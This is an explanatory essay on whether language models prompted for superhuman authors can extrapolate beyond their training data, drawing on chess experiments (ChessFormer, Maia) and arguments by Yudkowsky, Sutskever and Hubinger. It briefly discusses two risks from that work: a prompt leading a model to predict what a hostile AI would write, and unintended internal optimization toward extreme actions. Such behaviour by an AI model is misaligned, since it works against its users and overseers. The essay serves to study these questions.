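# Predicting authors more capable than any in the training data

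## What a text predictor does when told who is writing

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, given the text before it. Developers train it on a very large amount of mostly human writing, so it learns to continue a sentence, a proof or a chess game as people of very different ability would. A user can steer it by saying who is writing. For example, the model assigns different probabilities to what comes next when a page of algebra is headed "by a first-year student" than when it is headed "by a professor of mathematics".

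It is less clear what a text predictor does when the prompt describes an author more capable than any in the training data, such as a researcher from 2060 or a machine better at mathematics than anyone who has ever lived. The output might be better than anything in the data, or about as good as the best of it. It might also be a science-fiction story, since such descriptions mostly appear in science fiction.

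### Prediction, loss and sampling

Language models work on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) defines the model as a conditional probability distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), which gives the probability of each possible next token given all the tokens so far.

Training adjusts this distribution to lower a score called log loss, or cross-entropy. For each token in the training text, the loss is −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave that token. The loss is 1 bit for a token given probability 1/2 and 5 bits for a token given 1/32. Over many documents, the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies.

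Suppose that after a certain kind of passage, 27% of documents continue with a correct line of algebra and 73% with a wrong one. A model that assigns 27% probability to the correct line has an average loss of 0.84 bits at that point. A model that assigns it 90% would write better algebra but predict the documents less well, with an average loss of 2.47 bits.

A model that has had only this training is a base model. As a practical example of the same effect, *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) notes that base models can write high-quality code but often do not, because such code is not always the most probable continuation. In post-training, which comes next, developers give the model dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and adjust its parameters so that the Assistant's replies fit their preferences. This affects how to interpret an experiment, because a base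 model's output from a prompt about a brilliant author reflects prediction alone, while a post-trained model's output also reflects what the developers rewarded.

A program generates text from either kind of model by drawing one token from the distribution, appending it to the prompt and repeating. A setting called temperature, T, adjusts the distribution before each draw. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. Three candidates at 50%, 30% and 20% stay as they are at T = 1 and become about 66%, 24% and 11% at T = 0.5. As T approaches zero, the top candidate's probability approaches 100%. Low temperature favours the most probable token, which may not be the best one. The most probable token is the best one when many authors agree on the right move and those who get it wrong make different mistakes.

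### The prompt as evidence about an author

The definition of a language model does not mention authors, but a good predictor has to take account of them. Write c for the prompt, x for a possible continuation and a for a possible author. Then

$$P(x \mid c) = \sum_a P(a \mid c)\,P(x \mid a, c)$$

The probability that a continuation x follows a prompt c is an average, over all the authors, of the probability that each would write x next. Each author a is weighted by P(a | c), the probability of that author given the prompt. By Bayes' rule, this weight is proportional to how common the author is in the data times how likely that author was to write the prompt.

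Suppose novices wrote 90% of the documents in a corpus of worked algebra and experts wrote the other 10%. A novice's next line is correct 20% of the time and an expert's 90%. If the prompt gives no clue about which group the author belongs to, the chance that the next line is correct is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9, the 27% used above. Now suppose the prompt contains one skilled line of a kind that experts write at that point 40% of the time and novices 2%. An expert is 20 times as likely as a novice to write such a line, so the odds that the author is an expert rise from 1:9 to 20:9. A second such line multiplies the odds by 20 again.

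A bare claim of expertise works by the same rule, and usually less well. Say that experts head 5% of their documents "by an expert" and that novices do so on 2% of theirs. Say also that one novice in a thousand writes "by the greatest mathematician who will ever live", and one expert in ten thousand. (All of these numbers are invented for the arithmetic.)

| What the prompt contains | Weight on the expert | Chance that the next line is correct |
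|---|---|---|
| Nothing informative | 10% | 27% |
| One skilled line | 69% | 68% |
| Two skilled lines | 98% | 88% |
| "By an expert" | 22% | 35% |
| "By the greatest mathematician who will ever live" | 1% | 21% |

The claim in the last row is worse than no claim at all. A claim about the author is itself text that somebody wrote, and it helps only to the extent that better authors are more likely to write it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "observation conditional" to make the general point that a user can condition a predictor on certain text having appeared, but not on the text being true.

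In the table, the chance of a correct line also never exceeds the expert's 90%, however much skilled text the prompt contains, because the weights sum to one.

Once sampling starts, the model's own output also counts as evidence about who is writing. If the expert has a weight of 69% and the model happens to sample a wrong line, which a novice is eight times more likely to write, the expert's weight drops to 22%. The following lines then get worse. The text has no fixed author at any stage. Shanahan and colleagues compare this to a game of twenty questions in which the model has supposedly thought of an object. If the player gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the answer, the model may name a different object that also fits all the earlier replies, because those replies narrowed the set of candidates without picking one.

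Nobody programs the sum over authors into a network, so whether trained networks behave this way has to be tested. The clearest demonstration is a toy experiment in *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022). Andreas imagined an encyclopedia with three kinds of author in equal numbers: some believe one set of propositions, some believe another, and some believe both sets, contradictions included. He generated 10,000 ten-sentence articles, each by a single author and without author labels, and trained a small network to predict them. When he sampled from the network, 31% of the articles fitted the first kind of author, 33% the second, and 36% only the third. The network had inferred the kind of author, because a linear classifier could recover it from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. The inference also controlled what the network wrote. When Andreas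 set the internal state to its average for the first kind of author, the network produced that author's propositions 89% of the time.

Evidence from real text is messier but supports the same conclusion. Andreas describes a 2017 experiment by Radford and colleagues, who trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. One unit predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review's rating was good or bad, and setting that unit high or low made the network write favourable or hostile reviews.

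*Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) applies the arithmetic of the novice and the expert almost directly. It takes replies from a post-trained model working under a hidden instruction and measures the probability a base model assigns to them under each of two one-paragraph descriptions of the assistant. A single reply often gives only weak evidence for one description over the other, so the method adds the log likelihood ratios from many replies, which is equivalent to multiplying the ratios.

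*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) tests whether a model adopting a persona can recognize what it wrote as that persona. The model writes one-sentence news summaries under various personas, then judges under each persona whether a given summary is its own. It claimed each persona's summaries most often when judging as that same persona, at a mean rate of 78%. The paper calls implicit Bayesian inference a plausible explanation but notes that its evidence is correlational.

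In all of these experiments, the hidden author is either of a kind found in the model's training data or one the model can imitate. The results support the sum-over-authors account within the range of that data, but they don't show what a network computes for an author outside it.

The hidden variable may also include more than the author. Hubinger and colleagues find it implausible that large models represent only a single writer, since what people write depends heavily on their surroundings. They argue that a predictor has to model the world that produced the text and the process that collected it, including when the text appeared, on what site, whether it was meant seriously, and how it passed the filters into the training set. The sum then runs over whole situations, so a strange prompt has many more possible explanations.

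### What "more capable" means

To compare authors' capability, we need a measure, such as the share of problems solved or a chess rating. Even with a measure, "more capable than any author in the data" can mean three things, each harder to achieve than the last.

The weakest is to beat each author taken singly. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, define this formally. If R is the average reward on a test, f₁ to fₖ are the sources of the data and f̂ is the trained predictor, then transcendence means

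$$R(\hat f) > \max_i R(f_i)$$

A stricter standard is to do better than a committee of all the authors that always takes the answer of its best-qualified member. Suppose a doctor scores 90% on medical questions and 30% on legal ones, and a lawyer scores the reverse. On an even mixture, each scores 60%. A model that scores 80% on both subjects beats each of them on the mixture but falls short of the pair, who would score 90% by dividing the work.

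The third meaning is to produce what no human could. This standard does not depend on the corpus. A model trained only on the games of weak chess players could beat every one of them, and their committee, and still lose to a good club player. People who hope to get superhuman research by prompting have this third meaning in mind, and evidence that a model meets the first standard does not by itself show that it can meet the third.

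### Three outcomes, and a way round them

A network extrapolates if asking it for more skill than the data contains yields more skill. The 90% ceiling does not rule this out, because it holds for a sum over the authors in the data, and a network does not store a list of authors. It might have learned skill as a quantity, much as the review network learned favourability, and a prompt might push that quantity past the highest value seen in training. How much this would achieve depends on what separates a good author from a better one. If the network already computes the right answer and then lowers its probability to allow for human slips, asking for a better author could remove the slips and raise that probability from 90% to 99%. If the better answer needs reasoning that nobody in the data carried out, removing slips would not help, and the network would have to do new work. It could do some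 of that work in the text itself, since a model that writes out its steps gets more computation than one that answers at once.

Saturation means that quality stops rising at about the level of the best authors in the training data. One cause is lack of ability. Shanahan and colleagues give the example of a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup. Prompted to play a knowledgeable assistant, it may well name France, the 2018 winner, as champion, because describing a character as knowledgeable doesn't give the model new knowledge. The other cause is that the model has the ability, but predicting the text doesn't involve using it. Hubinger and colleagues argue that if a model only ever predicts text from the present, prompting can't elicit a skill that no present author could plausibly show, even when the model has that skill. A wrong answer alone doesn't reveal whether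 the network lacks the skill or gave the right answer a low probability. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* raises the related question of whether the difficulty of predicting Internet text is limited by the intelligence of the smartest human who wrote any of it. Even if predicting text takes more skill than writing it, the extra skill need not appear in what the model writes.

In the last row of the table, the model reinterprets the prompt, and the claim of supreme ability makes it assign more probability to the kind of people who make such claims. Fiction, parody, forgery and plain error are all common in training data and superhuman authors are absent from it, so these ordinary explanations will often be more probable. Hubinger and colleagues observe that a post entitled "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" would suit an April Fools' joke as well as a serious prompt.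 They suggest adding evidence, such as the same post still being up on later days or detailed reviews from other sources. They also warn that if a prompt describes something no human could have written today, one of the few remaining explanations is that a hostile AI wrote it, and the model may then predict what such an AI would write.

A single prompt can produce a mixture of these. Half of the samples might read as fiction and half as competent work by an ordinary professor, and an average score would not show this split.

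Another way to get better text, without asking for a better author, is to sample many outputs, score them with a verifier (a test suite, a proof checker, a judge) and keep the best. If a model writes a correct proof once in 32 attempts on average, then 32 samples contain at least one correct proof with probability 64%, and a checker can find it. Selecting a one-in-32 outcome is 5 bits of optimization, since log2(32) = 5. The improvement comes from the checker, which adds information about correctness that the prompt did not contain, while the predictor stays the same.

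### Optimizers, and why the answer matters

An optimizer, in the plain sense, is a system that searches among options for those that score well on some objective. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) use a stricter definition, which requires the system itself to perform the search and to represent the objective explicitly. A bottle cap, their example of something that fails this test, keeps water in a bottle very well but performs no search; its designer did the searching. Whether a system is an optimizer therefore depends on its internal structure, and good behaviour does not establish that it is one.

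In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger called optimization notoriously difficult to define and presented the mechanistic definition as one of several, and the one his paper uses. That definition is awkward to apply to people, who plainly search for ways to get what they want, because nobody has located a part of the human brain that explicitly encodes an objective.

The definition matters for interpreting results. A model that writes a brilliant move may have searched for it or may have learned a rule of thumb that yields it, and only evidence from inside the network can show which. When a model is sampled with a verifier, the whole system is an optimizer, and an engineer can see where the search happens, count the samples and switch it off. An engineer can't do the same for search that the network runs internally because the prompt called for an author who would have searched.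 The 2019 paper calls this possibility unintended optimization: a system runs a powerful search that its programmers never planned, which may lead to extreme actions outside the system's intended use. Prediction adds a further difficulty, because the objective would be the predicted author's, and the user may know only what the prompt claimed about that author.

Some researchers still think prediction is the safer approach. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* argues that a generative model has no preferences like an agent's and only weighs possible worlds by their likelihood, so one might use it to simulate a superhuman researcher working on AI safety. It adds that such models have alignment problems of their own. The proposal works only if the model can extrapolate beyond the authors in its training data, and the worry about unintended optimization applies if it does so by searching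 harder internally. A predictor whose ability levels off at that of the best authors gives much less cause for that worry, but it could not simulate a superhuman researcher.

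## Predicting the moves of a stronger chess player

In October 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky published two short essays about what an observer can know of a better player. In one of them, *Belief in Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he imagines a chess game between former world champion Garry Kasparov and an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky plays too weakly to tell the two apart by their moves. He would guess either player's next move by looking for the best move he could find, so he would make the same guess for both. He still expects Kasparov to win. His belief that Kasparov is the better player is therefore a belief about how the game will end, and a win for Mr. G would count against it.

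He compares this to being driven to the airport by a friend who knows the city. The passenger can't predict any single turn but can predict that the car will reach the airport, because the friend wants to get there and knows how.

*Vingean uncertainty*, a page on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, names this state of knowledge after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. As a program becomes more capable than we are, we grow less confident about its exact actions and more confident about their outcome. Vinge had wanted to write about the first human with amplified intelligence. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge would have had to think such a character's thoughts himself to write them down. A language model has much the same difficulty when prompted for text by a superhuman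 author.

### From accurate prediction to skill

Arbital argues that anyone who plays chess worse than Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov in 1997, can't predict its exact moves. If you knew exactly where Deep Blue would move, you could make that move yourself and play as well as it does. The Arbital article *Vinge's Principle* adds the qualifier "without machine aid", since a person with a copy of the program could run it.

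Human players vary their moves, so we need a version with probabilities. Let q(m | s) be the probability that the player makes move m in position s, and let p(m | s) be the predictor's estimate of it. The argument then has three steps:

1. The player's results against a given opponent depend only on q.
2. If p equals q in every position, a program that samples from p makes each move as often as the player does.
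3. The program's games then follow the same distribution as the player's, with the same share of wins.

Anyone with accurate predictions of a player's moves can therefore play at that player's strength. The accuracy has to be high, because errors add up over a game. If the predictor puts 1% of its probability on each turn on moves the player would never make, about a third of its 40-move games will contain at least one such move (1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%).

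The second step requires p to equal q, which is a much stronger condition than calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if, of all the moves given a 5% probability, the player makes about 5%. Arbital points out that someone who knows only the rules can achieve this. If Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, a forecast that gives each one 5% is perfectly calibrated, and sampling from it produces random play.

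Yudkowsky's other essay, *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008), describes a player that chooses each move by sampling from Yudkowsky's predictions of what Kasparov would play. He calls it RYK, short for Randomized Yudkowsky-Kasparov, and says it would play worse than Kasparov because it would sometimes make terrible moves that Kasparov never would. Several readers objected that if Yudkowsky knows Kasparov would never make a move, he should give it zero probability, and then RYK would never make it either.

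The objection is right about plainly bad moves, but a weak player can't give zero probability to every move that looks bad to him, because some of them are brilliant. Suppose he gives 1% to each of many odd-looking moves, and Kasparov plays one in a hundred of them. RYK plays them just as often, but picks them at random instead of picking the ones that work, as Kasparov does.

For the same reason, a surprising move means opposite things in the two cases. Arbital's version of RYK is RandomBlue, which picks its moves by sampling from a person's calibrated guesses about what Deep Blue will play. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you should expect to lose sooner, since its search probably found something you missed. The same move from RandomBlue should make you expect to win sooner, since the random draw probably landed on a poor move.

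One reader proposed another player, RKK, that samples its moves from Kasparov's own forecasts of what he would do. The reader claimed, without proof, that RKK would easily beat both RYK and Yudkowsky. If so, the strength of such a player depends on who makes the predictions, even when the person being predicted is the same.

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turns the argument into a proof by contradiction. Anyone who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions could make the same decisions and would be equally smart, which contradicts the definition of a superintelligence. The proof covers only precise and consistent prediction, and Yampolskiy notes that statistical prediction better than chance remains possible. Developers train language models to make statistical predictions, so the proof leaves open how well a model could predict a superhuman author.

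### Three candidate moves

Suppose a strong player has one move in mind in each position, and a predictor can only narrow it down to three candidates, so it gives each a probability of 1/3. Its log loss is log₂(3), about 1.58 bits per move. The predictor is well calibrated, since each candidate is the player's move a third of the time. A program that samples its moves from the predictor plays the strong player's move a third of the time.

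The table compares this predictor with others. Each position has 20 legal moves. The third predictor has the same knowledge as the second but assigns 90% probability to one of its three candidate moves, chosen by guesswork.

| What the predictor does | Average loss per move | How often sampling gives the strong move |
|---|---|---|
| Gives all 20 legal moves 5% | 4.32 bits | 5% |
| Gives three candidates 1/3 each | 1.58 bits | 33% |
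| Gives one of the three 90% by guesswork, the others 5% | 2.93 bits | 33% |
| Gives one of the three 80%, and is right 80% of the time | 0.92 bits | 66% |
| Knows the move | 0 bits | 100% |

The even split is the best prediction of the strong player's move given the information the predictor has. Being more confident than that information justifies nearly doubles the predictor's loss and doesn't improve its play. Only more knowledge about chess or about the player improves both.

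A model may truthfully forecast that the stronger player will choose one of three moves, each equally likely, but sampling outputs just one of them, without the uncertainty. This is a problem when the user wants a good move. If the other two candidates are nearly as good as the player's choice, the sampled play may be almost as strong as the player's. But suppose that in one position out of ten, one of the wrong candidates loses the game. The sampler then makes a losing move once in 30 turns on average, and makes at least one in about 74% of its 40-move games. Lowering the temperature doesn't help, because the three moves remain equally likely.

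The predictor might still know who will win. A language model could give Kasparov a 95% chance of beating an amateur, and then lose the game when a program samples Kasparov's moves from it one at a time. Arbital explains that a forecaster's move-by-move probabilities can conflict with their forecast of the result because nobody has the computing power to work out everything that follows from those probabilities. For a language model, the problem gets worse as the game goes on, because each weak move it samples is evidence that the player isn't Kasparov.

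### From skill to search

If a network predicts a strong player accurately, sampling from its predictions gives equally strong play. The network may still not be an optimizer in the mechanistic sense, because the prediction argument covers only how often it plays each move, not whether it finds them by searching.

Reliable results also don't show that a search took place. One reader of *Belief in Intelligence* objected that a pinball is sure to end up in the hole too, although nobody can calculate its path, and asked whether that made gravity intelligent. Another reader found a difference. If you know the chance that the ball goes left or right at each point, you can work out that it will reach the bottom. But as RYK shows, a probability for each of Kasparov's moves is not enough to work out that he will win. You also have to know that he is trying to.

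The thermostat is a harder case because, as a reader pointed out, if you set one to 20°C, you can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will come on. The heating comes on because that brings the room to 20°C, much as the friend turns left because that leads to the airport. But a thermostat only compares the room's temperature with its target and flips a switch, so a system can reach a goal reliably without searching through alternatives.

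A better argument for search starts from the difficulty of the task. Chess has far too many positions to memorize, and in some of them the winning move breaks every rule of thumb, so a player can find it only by working through the replies. If a network accurately predicts such moves in positions unlike any in its training data, it is plausible that the network calculates consequences internally. The argument is weak when familiar patterns are enough to find the move.

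Even if a network searches, its search may serve a different purpose from the player's. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) compares a predictor to an actress who knows someone well enough to guess which mistakes they will make. She can act out those mistakes without being as prone to them herself. Similarly, a network might search for the best move and then give it a low probability because the player would miss it. The search would look for winning moves, but the network would still output losing moves for a losing player. If the network came to predict a player who never misses anything, it would output the moves its search found best, and sampling from it would amount to running a chess optimizer.

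Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that the phrase "next-token predictor" describes an AI system at only one level, and that people are predictors at that level too. On this view, training a network on prediction doesn't rule out that it searches internally, though it doesn't show that it does. Inferring that a skilled network is an optimizer therefore requires the separate premise that this particular network gets its accuracy through search.

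### What the training loss leaves open

One might hope that training itself would decide whether a network extrapolates. It can't, for a simple reason. Write f(c) for the share of the training data in which context c appears, and ℓ(c) for the network's average loss on what follows it. The total training loss is

$$L = \sum_c f(c)\,\ell(c)$$

If the data contains no text by a superhuman author, f(c) is zero for every context that such an author really produced, so whatever the network would predict there is multiplied by zero.

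Suppose three networks are trained on chess games whose headers give the player's rating, a number that rises with playing strength. The ratings in these games run from 1000 to 2000. The invented figures below are the probabilities each network gives to the strongest move in a typical position.

| Rating in the header | Network that extrapolates | Network that saturates | Network that reinterprets |
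|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1500 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 2000 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3000 | 70% | 50% | 35% |

If the three networks also agree on everything else in the data, their training losses are identical. The last one treats "3000" as a typing error or a joke, and training doesn't penalize this. Only a prompt with a rating above 2000 would distinguish the networks, because the ratings in any further games from the same players also stop at 2000.

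The network's inductive bias, its tendency to learn some patterns rather than others that also fit the data, decides between the three. This bias depends on the architecture and the training procedure. A smooth rule that continues beyond 2000 may or may not be easier to learn than one that levels off. Lower loss on human text can make a network more generally capable, but it doesn't show which rule the network has learned for authors it has never seen.

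Training on ordinary text can still reward abilities that its authors lack. *GPTs are Predictors* gives the example of a list in which each line has the product of two primes followed by the primes themselves. The writer can pick 17 and 23 and multiply them to get 391, but the predictor has to produce 17 from 391. For large primes, factoring the product is far harder than multiplying, and Yudkowsky doesn't expect GPT models to manage it, but the loss would reward any progress. The results section of a scientific paper is similar, since the authors wrote down what they measured and the predictor has to guess it in advance.

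So predicting a text can take more ability than its writers had. A commenter on the post cautions that you can't infer much about the loss a particular system will reach from the lowest possible loss for the task. A network that has an ability also may not use it on request. Training on the list of primes rewards a network for factoring numbers that an ordinary person multiplied, but it gives no feedback on how to continue a page by someone who can factor huge numbers at sight. A network could learn to factor from such lists and still, when prompted for a superhuman mathematician, write what a good human mathematician would write.

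### A search that adjusts to the author

The most direct way for a network to extrapolate would be an internal search whose depth depends on the player's inferred skill. If the training games came from players of very different ability, the network could in principle learn a separate routine for each level, but it might be more efficient to learn one search with an adjustable depth. The network would infer the player's skill from the rating or the earlier moves and set the depth to match. Suppose it searched two moves ahead for a player rated 1000, four for 1500 and six for 2000. Given a header with a rating of 2500, it might then search eight moves ahead and find moves that nobody in the data would have found.

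This is a hypothesis about what a network might learn. The nearest thing to a working example is a statistical model. Regan (2024), of the University at Buffalo, predicts human chess moves by taking the value that a strong chess program gives each legal move and deriving the probability of each move from those values. In a simple formula of this kind, the probability of move i is proportional to

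$$e^{v_i/s}$$

where vᵢ is the value of the move and s measures how error-prone the player is. Suppose there are three moves, of which the second is 0.3 pawns worse than the best and the third is a full pawn worse. With s = 0.5 the player chooses them 59%, 33% and 8% of the time. With s = 0.1 the best move gets 95%.

Someone could fit s to amateurs and then set it lower than any human's. The formula would then pick the chess program's top-rated move almost every time and play better than any person, because its values come from a superhuman program. Halving s in this formula has exactly the same effect as halving the sampling temperature. A network trained only on human games has to learn its values from those games, so lowering s would improve its play only up to the quality of those values. Unlike lowering s, a deeper search can find moves that the network's initial evaluation undervalued.

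The deeper search could fail for several reasons. A network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can perform in sequence before it outputs a token. *GPTs are Predictors* suggests, as a loose figure, that GPT-4 might have 200 layers. If each move of lookahead used 25 layers, such a network could look at most eight moves ahead. Even within that limit, the network may never have learned the deeper part of the search. If predicting the players in the data never requires more than six moves of lookahead, training has not adjusted the network's parameters to perform a seventh correctly.

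A chess search also depends on how well it evaluates the positions it reaches. A network that learned to evaluate positions from amateurs may repeat their errors, in which case looking further ahead corrects only some of its mistakes. Finally, a higher requested rating has to change the network's skill setting. The network may discount a rating of 2500, or it may have learned skill as a few broad classes of player, with no class for players stronger than those in its data. Giving game models requests above the range of their data tests all this directly.

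Writing out the steps would relax the limit set by the network's number of layers, but the predicted author has to be someone who writes them out. A chess record lists moves without the calculations behind them, and a published proof usually omits the failed attempts. A network that predicts such documents faithfully will also leave out the steps, even when writing them out would have helped.

### Sutskever's claim

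The best-known optimistic answer came from Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, in a March 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel suggested that predicting the next token might only ever match human performance. Sutskever disagreed, saying that you can ask a smart enough network what a person with great insight, wisdom and capability would do. He said the network has a good chance of extrapolating how such a person would behave, even if no such person exists.

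Patel asked where that insight would come from, and Sutskever answered that it would come from regular people's data. He argued that a network has to understand what produced a text to predict it well. For human text, that includes people's thoughts, feelings, ideas and ways of doing things. A network that understands how these characteristics shape behaviour can then guess what someone with a new combination of them would do, including someone with "far greater mental ability than the rest of us". He said this should work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

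The argument is most convincing for new combinations, such as an author who is expert in both medicine and law. It is less convincing for far greater mental ability, which isn't a mixture of things the network has seen. Sutskever's argument assumes that the network can extrapolate ability itself, and the adjustable search is one way it might do so.

An obvious reply comes from Yudkowsky's chess argument. We know that Kasparov calculates further than an amateur and is harder to fool. A predictor could use this to describe his style convincingly and still not know which of three moves he would choose. Similarly, a network might learn from ordinary people that insightful people question assumptions and check their work. It could then write in that style, and the checking might even catch some errors, but the network would still have to produce the insight itself, because the description doesn't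 contain it.

This reply doesn't refute Sutskever's claim, which assumes that the network is smart enough. Even if predicting a better thinker requires that thinker's skill, as in the chess argument, Sutskever says that a sufficiently good network may have it. The prompt would then draw out ability that the network has but doesn't show when it predicts ordinary people. The list of primes gives one reason to think that such hidden ability could arise. The interview doesn't establish whether this ability reaches far beyond the best human authors, or whether describing a brilliant person is enough to bring it out, and both depend on the particular network.

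*Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated* raises the more general objection, quoted from a book on evolving neural networks, that they interpolate well within the space of their training but extrapolate poorly outside it. The objection isn't a reply to Sutskever, and it is hard to apply because it isn't clear what counts as outside. A chess game with "3000" in the header has a rating outside the data, but most of its positions may resemble ones in the data. If skill is a direction that the network has learned to follow, the network may easily go a little beyond the strongest players in the data but be unable to go far beyond them, which would fit Sutskever's "not indefinitely".

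In November 2025 Sutskever told Patel that the models of the time generalized dramatically worse than people, according to the summary *Ilya Sutskever: From the Age of Scaling to the Age of Research*. His example was a model that fixes one bug by introducing another, then brings back the first when the user points out the second. This doesn't withdraw his earlier claim, which was about a network that is smart enough. But inferring the behaviour of a person who has never existed requires a model to generalize well, so the weakness he described in 2025 bears directly on the ability he relied on in 2023.

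## Chess models trained only on weak players

Chess players have ratings, so an experimenter can check whether a network plays better than everyone it learned from. Zhang and colleagues trained networks only on games by players below a chosen rating, then measured how well the networks played. They didn't ask the networks to play like a stronger player, and the networks never had access to ratings. Whether the networks outplayed everyone in their training data depended on the sampling temperature.

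### The ChessFormer experiment

Zhang and colleagues took the roughly one billion games played from January to October 2023 on Lichess, a free chess site that publishes its members' games. They kept only games by players rated below a cut-off of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The average Lichess player is rated about 1500. They trained a separate network of 50 million parameters for each cut-off and named them ChessFormer 1000, 1300 and 1500.

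Each network learned to predict the next character of game records, which contained the moves, written like "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and the result. The network never received the rules or a picture of the board, and it could write illegal moves. If it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts, it lost the game.

To measure strength, the researchers had each network play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three reduced levels. They had rated those levels at about 1550, 1840 and 2140 by playing them against Maia, an older family of networks that imitate human players.

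At a temperature of 0.001, which nearly always gives the most probable character, ChessFormer 1000 and ChessFormer 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. In one of the paper's analyses, ChessFormer 1000 was nearer 1450, which is still 450 points above the best player in its data. A player with that lead has an expected score of about 93%. Both networks exceeded the rating cut-offs on their training data only at low temperatures, and ChessFormer 1500 didn't exceed its cut-off at any temperature.

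A similar result with a different kind of network inspired the experiment. In a blog post about the work, Zhang and colleagues write that the weakest Maia network learned from players rated 1100 to 1200 but plays at about 1500.

### Why temperature 1 is not enough

Zhang and colleagues prove that a network sampled at temperature 1 can't earn a higher average reward than the best player in its training data, assuming that all the players face the same positions and have equal weight in the data.

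1. At the lowest possible loss, the network's probability for a move y in position x is the average of the players' probabilities, f̂(y | x) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y | x).
2. The expected reward in a position is the reward of each move times its probability, added up. This is linear in the probabilities, so averaging the players' probabilities also averages their rewards.
3. An average can't exceed the largest of the numbers that go into it. Therefore

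$$R(\hat f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

If three players score 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 per move, the network scores 0.5, as would someone who copied one of the three at random on each move.

The proof applies to single moves and does not directly cover whole games. Suppose one player always wins the opening and loses the endgame, while another does the reverse. If a player must win both phases to win the game, neither ever wins. A network that picked one of them at random to imitate in the opening, and picked again for the endgame, would win a quarter of its games. A network that predicts well would instead keep imitating the same player, because the opening moves reveal which one is playing. Each sampled game would then look like one player's game throughout, and the network's results would again be an average of the players' results.

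### Low temperature as a vote

At a temperature near zero, the network plays the move with the highest average probability across the players. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a beginner playing whichever move an auditorium full of 1000-rated players shouts loudest. Some of those players will miss that the queen is under attack, but most will usually notice.

Suppose three players each find the right move in a certain position 40% of the time, and each makes one particular mistake the other 60% of the time. The table shows how often a network trained on all three players' games plays the right move.

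| Temperature | Each player makes a different mistake | All three make the same mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 16% |
| 0.1 | 99.7% | 2% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

When the players' mistakes differ and each gets 20% of the probability, the right move is the most likely at 40%, so lowering the temperature favors it. When the players share a mistake, that mistake gets 60%, and lowering the temperature removes the right move instead.

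If the players who make different mistakes each voted for one move, with ties broken at random, they would choose the right move only about half the time. The network does much better because its probabilities reflect how often each player would make each move over many attempts, which amounts to collecting thousands of votes from each player.

A vote can work even with one player. Suppose a player makes the best move on one turn in ten and otherwise picks at random from all 20 legal moves. The best move then has a 14.5% probability and every other move 4.5%, so a network trained on this player's games and sampled at a very low temperature would play perfectly. Zhang and colleagues prove the general result for any player whose errors are uniformly random. Human errors aren't uniformly random, because people tend to fall for the same traps.

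To find out where the improvement came from in real games, the researchers took 100 games that ChessFormer 1000 had played at low temperature against Stockfish's weakest level. For every move, they sampled 100 alternatives at temperature 1 and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each. Low temperature raised the average chance of winning from 37.8% to about 40%. Much of the gain came from a small number of positions, and in some of them the chance rose by more than five percentage points. This fits the way weak players lose, by playing reasonably and then making one serious blunder.

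The network's moves were still far from perfect. Only 29.6% matched Stockfish's first choice, up from 22.6%.

The network's own moves may also have helped, since a game without blunders is evidence of a better player. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from that of the vote.

### When players make the same mistakes

Zhang and colleagues think ChessFormer 1500 failed to outplay the players it was trained on because those players were not diverse enough. In their view, a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, so removing the slips gives 1500-level play. A 1500-rated player, they say, does not similarly resemble a careless 2000-rated player, and makes errors that a vote does not remove.

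They tested this by measuring the entropy of the players' moves, which is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if players choose all the legal moves equally often. In positions with more than 100 recorded moves, entropy fell as the cut-off rose from 1000 to 1300 to 1500. This agrees with their account but doesn't establish it, because entropy falls both when players share a mistake and when they make fewer mistakes, as better players do. The measure also leaves out most of the middlegame, where nearly every position occurs only once.

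All three networks ended up near 1500, so another possible explanation is that a network of this size, reading bare game records, can't play much better whatever its data. A comparison in *CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026) makes this less likely. It describes a network of 210 million parameters, trained on games by players rated 1800 and above. That network beat ChessFormer 1500 with 163 wins, 30 draws and 7 losses, a lead of about 363 rating points, but it led Chess-GPT by only 166. Chess-GPT has about as many parameters as ChessFormer and reads the same kind of record, and Zhang and colleagues adapted its training code for their own networks. A network of ChessFormer's size can therefore play roughly 200 points better, probably because of different or longer training.

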